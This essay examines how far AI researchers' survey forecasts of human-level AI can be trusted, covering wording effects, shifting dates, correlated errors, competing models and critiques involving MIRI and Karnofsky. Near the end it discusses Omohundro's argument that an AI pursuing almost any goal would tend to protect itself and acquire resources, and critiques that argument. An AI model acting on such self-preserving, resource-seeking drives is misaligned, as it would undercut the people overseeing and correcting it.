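The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger than the one between years and probabilities, at 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in the latest round. It is also in the wrong direction, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too. The chance of automating every occupation by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of automating every task. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the 2023 forecasts, however, the chance of automating every task passes 50% in 2047, while the chance of automating every occupation is still only 20% in 2051.

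Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as versions of one question and combines the answers with equal weight. He also uses the median response, whereas AI Impacts averaged the probabilities. His combined forecast reaches 50% in 2073, 26 years later than the date most people quote. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Readers who know the survey through other people's work have probably seen only the earlier date, for tasks.

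### What random groups can reveal

Nearly all of this evidence compares different people. To avoid confusion, AI Impacts gives each respondent either years or probabilities throughout the survey. It assigns the versions at random, so the two groups should hold similar views on average. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about every task, or about 850 for each version. With groups that large, chance is unlikely to explain why one group's timeline was twice as long as the other's.

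At least some respondents must therefore have been sensitive to the wording, but we can't tell which ones. The averages would differ by 17 years if everyone would have given a date 17 years later in the other group, or if half would have shifted by 34 years and the rest not at all. So a particular researcher may still have a coherent forecast.

This comparison also misses inconsistency within individuals, such as a researcher who would say 2035 on Monday and 2060 on Friday. Doctor B's scores vary in this way, and the index would penalise it. Much of this variation cancels out in a large survey, but the wording effect doesn't, because it pushes many people in the same direction. Surveying ten times as many researchers would make the average more precise but wouldn't show which version of the question gives the answer to believe.

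### Innocent explanations

Respondents may not have read the questions about tasks and occupations as equivalent. Sandkühler and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between the answers, but they point out two other differences. One is that AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption before asking about tasks, but not before asking about occupations. People asked about occupations could therefore allow for wars or other disasters that delay AI.

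By 2051, the forecast for every task is above 50%, and the forecast for every occupation is 20%. If no automation could follow a disaster, respondents would need to give a disaster at least a 60% chance to bring 50% down to 20%. If some automation could still follow, that chance would need to be even higher. It seems unlikely that most AI researchers expected science to collapse within 28 years, so the instruction can explain only part of the gap.

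The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People asked about "every task" did not have to look for the hardest one, and may have pictured typical tasks. If so, the later date, for all occupations, may be the more considered answer, though far fewer people quote it.

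Answers to another question in the survey support the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. If progress continued at that rate, the median time left would be 19 years, close to the 24 years forecast for every task and far from the 93 years forecast for every occupation. But this is the median across areas of AI, and machines will not be able to do every task until the slowest area reaches human-level performance.

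Different interpretations of human-level AI can't easily explain the gap between answers about years and answers about probabilities, because both versions of the question used the same definition. Respondents who doubt that machines will ever do everything may have found this easier to express as a probability, since they could enter 0%, whereas someone asked for a year had to enter a very large number. Some did, and the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years. However, these doubters affect the median much less than the mean, and the median wait for the automation of every task still doubled.

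Haste is another possible explanation. The survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many topics, and only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Most probably formed an opinion while answering. AI Impacts had tested its questions by asking people to think aloud as they answered, which can reveal confusing wording but doesn't help when respondents have no existing view to report. Adamczewski remarks that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable".

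The researchers' answers would be no more informative for having been given in haste, though haste would be a fair excuse and they might do better with a week to think. Other people are also sensitive to wording. In an experiment described by Sandkühler and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they saw examples of very unlikely events before answering. Grace doubts that this result would hold up widely, since as far as she knows researchers have observed it only once.

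### Updating or instability?

The date for every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the fourteen months between the two surveys. If respondents had learned nothing, their dates should if anything have moved slightly later, because another year had passed without human-level AI.

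Researchers from the two original conferences made up 58% of the 2023 sample and gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the shift did not come from surveying different kinds of people. Changes in wording can't explain it either, because AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

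The wait for every occupation was much longer to begin with, so a shift of 48 years there is not necessarily more erratic than one of 13. The table below compares each new forecast with the wait that would have remained if the previous date had not changed.

| Surveys compared | Remaining wait for every task | Remaining wait for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2022 | 3% shorter | 25% longer |
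| 2022 and 2023 | 35% shorter | 34% shorter |
| 2023 and 2024 | 22% shorter | 20% shorter |

Between the last two rounds, the predicted waits for AI to do every task and every occupation shrank by almost the same proportion, as we should expect if researchers concluded that AI was advancing faster and applied that to whichever question they received. The wait for every occupation has stayed about four times as long as the wait for every task since 2022. The wording effect is therefore large but fairly stable, so the change between rounds is probably more informative than the date in any single round.

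The change between 2016 and 2022 fits this account badly. The forecast date for automating every task hardly moved, while the date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later. Researchers could reasonably have become more or less optimistic, but it is hard to think of a discovery that would delay the automation of all jobs by decades without changing the date for all tasks.

The forecasts for narrower milestones also raise doubts about the 13-year shift in 2023. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023. In the second survey, researchers expected 21 of them earlier and 11 later, and the average date moved only one year earlier. If they had cut every wait by a third, a milestone seven years away would have moved by more than two years. News about AI in 2023 should have been most useful for predicting the next few years, but researchers changed their distant forecasts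 proportionally more. ChatGPT was perhaps less relevant to tasks like folding laundry than to writing, but some of the shift may also reflect a general sense that AI had become exciting.

### Comparison with other forecasters

Forecasters outside the survey also moved toward earlier dates. Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median date for human-level AI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. This shortened the expected wait, as of 2025, from 14 years to six, a 57% drop. AI researchers shortened their expected wait by 22% over the fourteen months to December 2024, or about a third over two years at the same rate. Both groups saw the same news, so their agreement on direction is weak evidence that they were right, but it makes random instability a less likely explanation for the shift.

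The date of the Metaculus forecast is harder to compare, because forecasters often define the event differently. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s in early 2026. These estimates may be for machines that fall well short of doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

Under a looser definition of artificial general intelligence, some researchers say it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, which defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22.3% said it already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Yet 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% therefore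 apparently thought both that AI needed a fundamental breakthrough and that general intelligence was already here or would arrive within five years. That is possible if they expect the breakthrough soon, but they would then be confidently predicting the kind of insight that Armstrong and Sotala thought hardest to forecast. The poll is small, and its sample may not be representative.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel answered two questions about the same trend in AI software work, so its answers can be checked against each other. The median expert expected the length of task that AI can manage to grow from 1.5 hours in April to between 3 and 3.5 hours by December, roughly one doubling in eight months. Reaching eight hours would then take only 1.2 to 1.4 more doublings, but the experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. The two answers are consistent only if each later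 doubling takes well over two years, about four times as long as in 2026. The public's date of 2037 implies more than seven years per doubling.

The experts may have expected such a slowdown. Growth in computing power may well slow before 2030, though hardly that soon or that sharply. Or they may have extended the recent trend when asked about December and relied on a vaguer sense of caution when asked for a distant date. We can't tell which from the medians, because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other.

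The panel also asked some of the same people twice about AI's effect on society by 2040, which is closer to what Weiss and Shanteau had in mind than comparing random groups. But the second round came months later, when there was a great deal of new evidence to learn from. Asking researchers the same timeline question again after a week or two, before they had much reason to change their minds, would show how unstable their individual forecasts are.

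## How much weight expert surveys deserve

Rewording a survey question can shift AI researchers' timeline forecasts by decades, which is one more sign that the forecasts are unreliable. The argument concludes that because of this unreliability, people should be more uncertain about timelines and give expert forecasts little weight. But anyone who relies less on experts has to rely more on something else, which may be worse.

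Armstrong and Sotala granted that non-experts have all the same weaknesses as experts, so a non-expert's forecast is only as good as the argument for it. To judge that argument fairly, they suggested hiding the author's name, or at least asking whether it would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. An expert gets a little more leeway, because her experience may support a step that she can't fully justify. The psychology of expertise is a reason to reduce that leeway when she predicts a date for human-level AI, but not to give it to journalists or our own first impressions instead.

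### Uncertainty in both directions

AI could arrive soon even if experts don't know when it will arrive, and trusting their forecasts less can make very early arrival seem more likely. Suppose a forecaster expects a wait of 24 years, the median from the 2023 survey. She thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that this is right to within a factor of two, so between 12 and 48 years. If her uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of multiples), she gives a 2% chance to AI within 6 years and a 2% chance to a wait of more than 96. Then she reads Shanteau, trusts the survey less, and widens her factor from two to four. Her median is still 24 years, but each of those chances rises to 16%.

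To move her median later, she would need a separate reason to think that experts' dates are too early. Selection effects in published predictions might be one. But the Forecasting Research Institute found in late 2025 that benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' expectations, which suggests that the dates are too late.

*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends dismissing long-range forecasts that come with low confidence. A government that follows this advice still has to decide whether to prepare for human-level AI, and doing nothing makes sense only if that AI is distant, harmless or beyond the government's control. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that guessing is unavoidable because policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future. Officials who ignore forecasts still rely on an unstated one, which nobody can examine.

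In his MIRI essay, Muehlhauser quantifies this uncertainty by ruling out 70% confidence that AI is less than 30 years away, or that it is more than 100 years away. Both main forecasts from the 2023 survey fall within these limits. The forecast for every task rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, and even if it kept rising at that pace, it would reach only 62% by 2053, thirty years after the survey. The forecast for every occupation reached 50% after 93 years, which leaves a less than 50% chance that this is more than a century away. The limits are too loose to favor either forecast, although their 50% dates are 69 years apart.

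Muehlhauser's limits also go out of date. In 2013, the first limit required forecasters to give more than a 30% chance that AI would arrive after 2043. Someone who applies it unchanged in 2026 must give the same chance to the years after 2056, even though AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. A forecaster who applied it every year could not be confident of AI's arrival even a month beforehand. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts almost certainly break this limit. That alone doesn't make the forecasts unreasonable, because the group had evidence that Muehlhauser did not have.

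### What a thousand respondents can add

As with the predictions in MIRI's database, averaging a survey's answers cancels out the respondents' errors only if those errors are independent. Suppose 1,000 respondents each name a date that is typically wrong by 26 years, a figure borrowed from that database for illustration. If their errors were independent, the average date would typically be wrong by 26 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.8 years. Hardly anyone believes that a survey can date human-level AI that accurately.

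If the errors of any two respondents instead have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the average is

26 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) / 1,000)

A correlation of 0.5 leaves the average wrong by about 18 years. The table gives the typical error in years for other cases.

| Respondents | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 19.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 8.6 | 18.5 |
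| 1,000 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 18.4 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between respondents' errors makes the large survey's error ten times what it would be if the errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, the last 900 respondents reduce the error of the average by about a month.

We can split each respondent's error into a part that everyone shares and a part that is theirs alone. If the correlation between respondents' errors is 0.5, each part is typically about 18 years. Averaging removes only the individual part. Sandkühler and colleagues warn against reading too much into a large sample. They explain that the confidence interval around their 2023 forecast is narrower than the one for 2022 because they asked more people, not because the respondents' predictions had converged.

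AI researchers read the same papers and react to the same news. Their forecast for when AI could do every task moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. At least one of the two forecasts must therefore be wrong by 6.5 years or more, which is several times the error we would expect from independent mistakes in samples that large. The researchers also answer the same questions, so wording that leads to earlier dates affects everyone who sees it. Many of them may also have gone into AI because they expected it to succeed.

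Survey respondents can share an error even if each of them reasoned well. A war that destroyed the main chip factories, or a treaty to slow AI development, could delay human-level AI past the dates almost all of them gave. Choosing respondents more carefully would not remove this kind of error.

Adding a second kind of evidence would therefore improve a forecast more than surveying another thousand researchers. If another method is also typically wrong by 18 years, but for reasons unrelated to the researchers' mistakes, averaging the two would reduce the typical error to about 13 years. Sandkühler and colleagues recommend combining surveys with other noisy methods, including trend extrapolation, economic models, comparisons with similar past events and predictions by professional forecasters.

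The same arithmetic shows how much to defer to a survey. When two estimates have unrelated errors, the best combination weights each in proportion to one divided by the square of its typical error. A reader whose own guess is typically wrong by 40 years should give 83% of the weight to a survey that is typically wrong by 18, even though 18 years is a large error. Someone with a model that is typically wrong by only 10 years should give the same survey 24%. Nobody knows the real errors for AI timelines, and most people would probably underestimate their own. A layperson's guess may also be based on what experts have said, in which case it adds little to the survey.

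### Are expert dates nearly worthless?

Armstrong took the harshest view, writing in a comment on the LessWrong essay *Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes* that he had shown expert opinion to be "nearly worthless" for establishing AI timelines. The lack of feedback and the wide spread of predicted dates still support his view of individual experts, but he and Sotala later agreed that the apparent match between expert and non-expert predictions was an error.

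A date with a large error can still be useful, depending on what someone wants to know. An investor choosing between 2032 and 2042 can do little with a survey that may be wrong by 18 years. But Muehlhauser wanted to know whether AI was several decades away or a few thousand years away, and for that purpose an error of 18 years, or even 50, would hardly matter. The survey would be useless to him only if the researchers were wrong by centuries. They might be, for instance if nearly all of them wrongly believed that today's methods could lead to human-level AI. We can't use Shanteau's list to check whether they have made that mistake, so we would have to look at the methods themselves.

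The people who run the surveys make modest claims for them. Sandkühler and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and count the effects of wording as evidence against the accuracy of their own results. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they are familiar with the technology. Grace would prefer trustworthy quantitative models where they exist. Without them, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. She regards the survey results as rough estimates that justify urgent further analysis more than they justify acting on the exact numbers.

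Grace has another argument, which would hold even if every date in the survey were wrong. People had often assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it causing human extinction, and a survey can test this directly because it is a claim about researchers' opinions. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These answers refute the assumption, though they are poor evidence of how likely extinction is.

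In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander gives the researchers more credit. He jokes that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts in the 2016 survey. Levermore's check of that survey supports him on the overall pace of the narrower milestones, but offers less support for the experts' date for human-level AI, which moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one.

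### Better forecasters

Readers who distrust the average researcher can look for people with better records. Armstrong and Sotala looked for a good record, testable predictions, closeness to the evidence and less rigid theories, and they took the last two criteria from Tetlock. But they warned that even with these criteria, outsiders usually can't tell which side of a strong disagreement is right.

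AI experts predicted several AI results better than superforecasters did, which is some reason to prefer their forecasts about AI. Short-range scores are less helpful for choosing among forecasters. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later, so a panel chosen for its accuracy on those questions could still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

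Muehlhauser describes a method of Tetlock's, "adversarial collaboration", that might make track records more informative. Rival camps agree in advance on tests of their dispute and on how much each side will change its mind after each possible result. The camps may agree on benchmark scores, so they have to find a question that divides them, such as how many jobs AI will be doing by 2028.

Some forecasters think they have little reason to defer to anyone. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave roughly a 25% chance to full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The commenter did not think deferring to other experts would lengthen this forecast by much. That may be sensible for someone who has studied the question for years, since few of the survey's respondents had thought about it extensively.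 But anyone with a confident view can say the same, even if the view is baseless. Forecasters who reason this way could ask whether they would accept the same reasoning from an equally well-read person who expected AI in 2070.

### Explicit models

Models might seem to deserve more weight than expert surveys, because readers can inspect them. Sandkühler and colleagues compare median dates from several models and several forecasts based mainly on judgement, taking most of them from a 2023 review. Some of these forecasts are for general AI and others for transformative AI.

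| Forecast | Median year |
|---|---|
| *Models* | |
| Biological anchors | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | After 2100 |
| Insight-based model | After 3000 |
| *Judgement* | |
| Metaculus, in 2023 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra, in 2022 | 2040 |
| Samotsvety, a group of forecasters | 2043 |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers, every task | 2047 |
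| Holden Karnofsky, in 2021 | 2060 |

The judgements fall within 21 years of one another, while the models differ by more than nine centuries. This doesn't make judgement more accurate, because the forecasters knew of one another's work and may have converged without learning anything about the date. (Including the survey's forecast for every occupation, 2116, would also widen the judgements' range considerably.) The models disagree so much because each makes a different assumption about what has to happen first. Someone who thinks that AI needs no rare insights can reject the insight-based model for that reason, but it is much harder to say what is wrong with a hunch.

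Comparing assumptions does not always reveal why people disagree. In the published discussion *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil tried to find the source of their disagreement. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive while developers could still make rapid gains by spending more on computing power, whereas Cotra thought it would more likely arrive after those gains had run out. Erdil thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for unexpected problems. According to the summary, the points identified in the discussion probably explained some, but not most, of the gap between Cotra and Kokotajlo. Even professional modellers may rely largely on judgements they haven't managed to put into words.

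### A question with no profession

All of these positions assume that we know who the experts are. Holden Karnofsky questions this in *AI Timelines*, a 2021 essay with the same title as that discussion. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned reports on when transformative AI would arrive. The reports drew on AI research, neuroscience, growth economics, the history of technology and probability theory. No job or credential covers all of these, and Karnofsky concluded that no field of experts was devoted to the question.

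He objected in particular to relying only on AI researchers. He compared this to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they know part of the subject but forecasting is a different activity from building the technology. This difference changes what we can learn from Shanteau, who studied professionals doing the work their profession recognised them for. AI researchers earn their reputations by building AI systems, so when one of them gets a date wrong, the error falls outside the work they are recognised for, as when a doctor misjudges next year's hospital budget.

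Karnofsky did not think we should wait for a field to develop. If AI is coming soon, waiting could use up the time left to prepare, much as governments lost time at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. He also thought publishing a clear argument was the best way to find its flaws, because critics rarely bother with claims that nobody takes seriously. And he warned that someone who always demands an expert consensus will never be among the first to act on a new problem. These are good reasons to act under uncertainty, but they don't make any particular date more likely. They apply equally to many other alarming claims that experts have not examined, so Karnofsky still needed his reports to show why this one deserved attention.

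Holden Karnofsky estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A survey of AI researchers gave similar figures of about 20%, 50% and 70%, but it was one of his sources, so the similarity is not independent support. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, outside critics found his probabilities reasonable given the reports he used, and judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of those reports. Their review helps check whether he summarised his evidence fairly, but the evidence itself could still be wrong.

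Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion of AI timelines in 2021 was small, homogeneous and insular. Something closer to a field has formed since then, and projects such as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have given short-range forecasters more repetition and feedback. But if the discussion is still small, homogeneous and insular, its members' errors are probably highly correlated, and agreement among even a large number of them deserves only as much weight as the opinion of a few people.

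### Does the argument count against MIRI?

If Shanteau's conditions disqualify AI researchers as forecasters, they seem to disqualify MIRI too. MIRI published the case against expert timelines, but its own work made sense only if smarter-than-human AI might arrive before too long. Its researchers had never seen such an AI arrive either, and they had no more feedback on their forecasts than anyone else.

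Muehlhauser could reply that his doubts about experts applied to himself too. He admitted that he could not predict AI, and he did not name a date. MIRI did not need a date, because a substantial chance of AI within a few decades is enough to justify some preparation. If experts are unreliable, nobody can confidently rule out that chance. This position is consistent, and it answers the charge as long as MIRI claims nothing stronger.

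But the limits are less even-handed than they look. Someone certain that AI will arrive between 31 and 99 years from now satisfies both. Yudkowsky could be completely sure of his one to ten decades without breaking the limits, provided he gave enough weight to the later ones. Aaronson would break them if he were 70% confident in his few thousand years. A general distrust of forecasters can't justify treating the two men differently.

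The limits also don't follow from ignorance. One report that Karnofsky summarises estimated when transformative AI would arrive from very little information: how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort and computing power they had used, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Its central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. If the probability kept rising after 2100 at the same rate as between 2060 and 2100, it would reach about 24% a century after the report, leaving 76% for later dates. This breaks Muehlhauser's second limit. To defend the limit, he would need positive evidence that AI was likely to come sooner, and he acknowledged that he had not set out his reasoning in detail.

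Some of MIRI's supporters went further than he did. In the comments on *Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes*, one donor wrote that we seemed much closer to building AI than to finding a way to encode human values in it, and that the time left was getting "uncomfortably low". This claim compares the dates of two unprecedented events. If estimates of each date were typically wrong by 26 years, for unrelated reasons, the estimated gap between them would typically be wrong by about 37. Some errors could cancel, since a war might delay both kinds of research equally, but the claim still needs evidence about both dates, and by Shanteau's conditions expert judgement is weak evidence on either.

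Another reader asked how anyone would know if MIRI's work were useless. One reply suggested watching whether reputable outsiders rejected MIRI's assumptions, and cited a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers as a sign that philosophers had no compelling objection to one of its main predictions. Another suggested giving MIRI $150 million for basic research and waiting 15 to 20 years. Outside review can catch bad reasoning, but philosophers get no more feedback than MIRI on whether such predictions come true. Funding the research and waiting would provide real feedback, but the AI that MIRI was worried about might arrive first.

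### Does it count against confidence in AI risk?

*Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes* used Shanteau in a broader argument about which causes to fund. Its author belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and time do the most good. Many members wanted to fund work on preventing human extinction, including extinction caused by AI. The author replied that we can only guess about the far future and how to affect it, and decided to resume giving to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for strong evidence that a programme works. GiveWell's own experience was a reason for caution, since several programmes that sounded excellent had disappointed it on closer inspection.

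A more recent post, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, makes a similar complaint, that supporters of short AI timelines offer narratives and improvised models in place of the kind of evidence that would justify a public policy. This is fair criticism of anyone who states a short timeline as a fact. But no one can run a trial on the first arrival of human-level AI, so a forecast of 2100 fails the same standard as a forecast of 2030, and a critic who applies it only to early dates is assuming a late date without arguing for it.

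In his reply to the essay, Armstrong agreed that expert dates were nearly worthless, but he thought claims about how AI systems would behave were "far more solid", because they depend much more on arguments than on expertise. His example was Omohundro's paper on AI drives, which argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, since these help with most goals. Armstrong compared AI to the iPhone. Forecasters had failed to predict the iPhone, but once it existed it was subject to the same economics, copying and competition as other products. Similarly, he thought we could have no idea when AI would arrive and still be fairly confident that it would be very dangerous.

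The distinction has some support in psychology. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitive answers, and a reader who follows an argument step by step doesn't have to trust the author's intuition. Omohundro's argument also doesn't depend on a date, so it avoids the question of timing, where forecasters have done worst.

However, Armstrong's own paper with Sotala gives a reason for caution. They wrote that unless every philosopher agrees an argument is correct, we still depend to some degree on its author's philosophical judgement. Omohundro's argument assumes that advanced AI will pursue its goals fairly consistently. Nobody had an advanced AI to examine when Armstrong defended the argument, so this assumption was also a judgement made without feedback.

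The iPhone comparison has the same weakness. Economists could be confident about competition because they had watched it affect thousands of earlier products, but nobody had comparable experience with advanced AI systems. We can safely apply a principle to a new case when it has been right many times before, and the principle behind AI drives had no such record. It is still easier to test than a timeline forecast, because researchers can now give AI agents goals and watch what they do, while they have no comparable way to test a predicted date.

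A tendency is also not enough to establish "high risk". Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, such as developers giving an AI the wrong goal and failing to notice in time. If each has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 33%. If each has a 60% chance, it is 8%. Two people could accept every step of Omohundro's reasoning and still differ this much because they disagree modestly about how likely each failure is.

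Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament disagreed about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Sandkühler and colleagues report a median of 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. The participants had reason to exchange arguments, because the organisers rewarded persuasive ones. Part of the gap may come from timelines, since AI that arrives after 2100 can't cause extinction before then. But if the superforecasters agreed with the AI experts about the danger once AI existed, they would have to think its arrival by 2100 only about one-eighth as likely as the experts did. It seems more plausible that they also judged the danger differently, which is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's view that arguments had largely settled the matter.

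Armstrong's division also leaves donors with a question about timing. Even if advanced AI is sure to be dangerous, there is little reason to fund work on the danger now if such AI is a thousand years away. Donors don't need to know whether it will come in 2035 or 2060, but they do need some grounds for thinking it could come within decades. The surveys can provide those grounds, which Omohundro's argument can't, because even respondents who are wrong by a generation may still be right that advanced AI is not a thousand years away.
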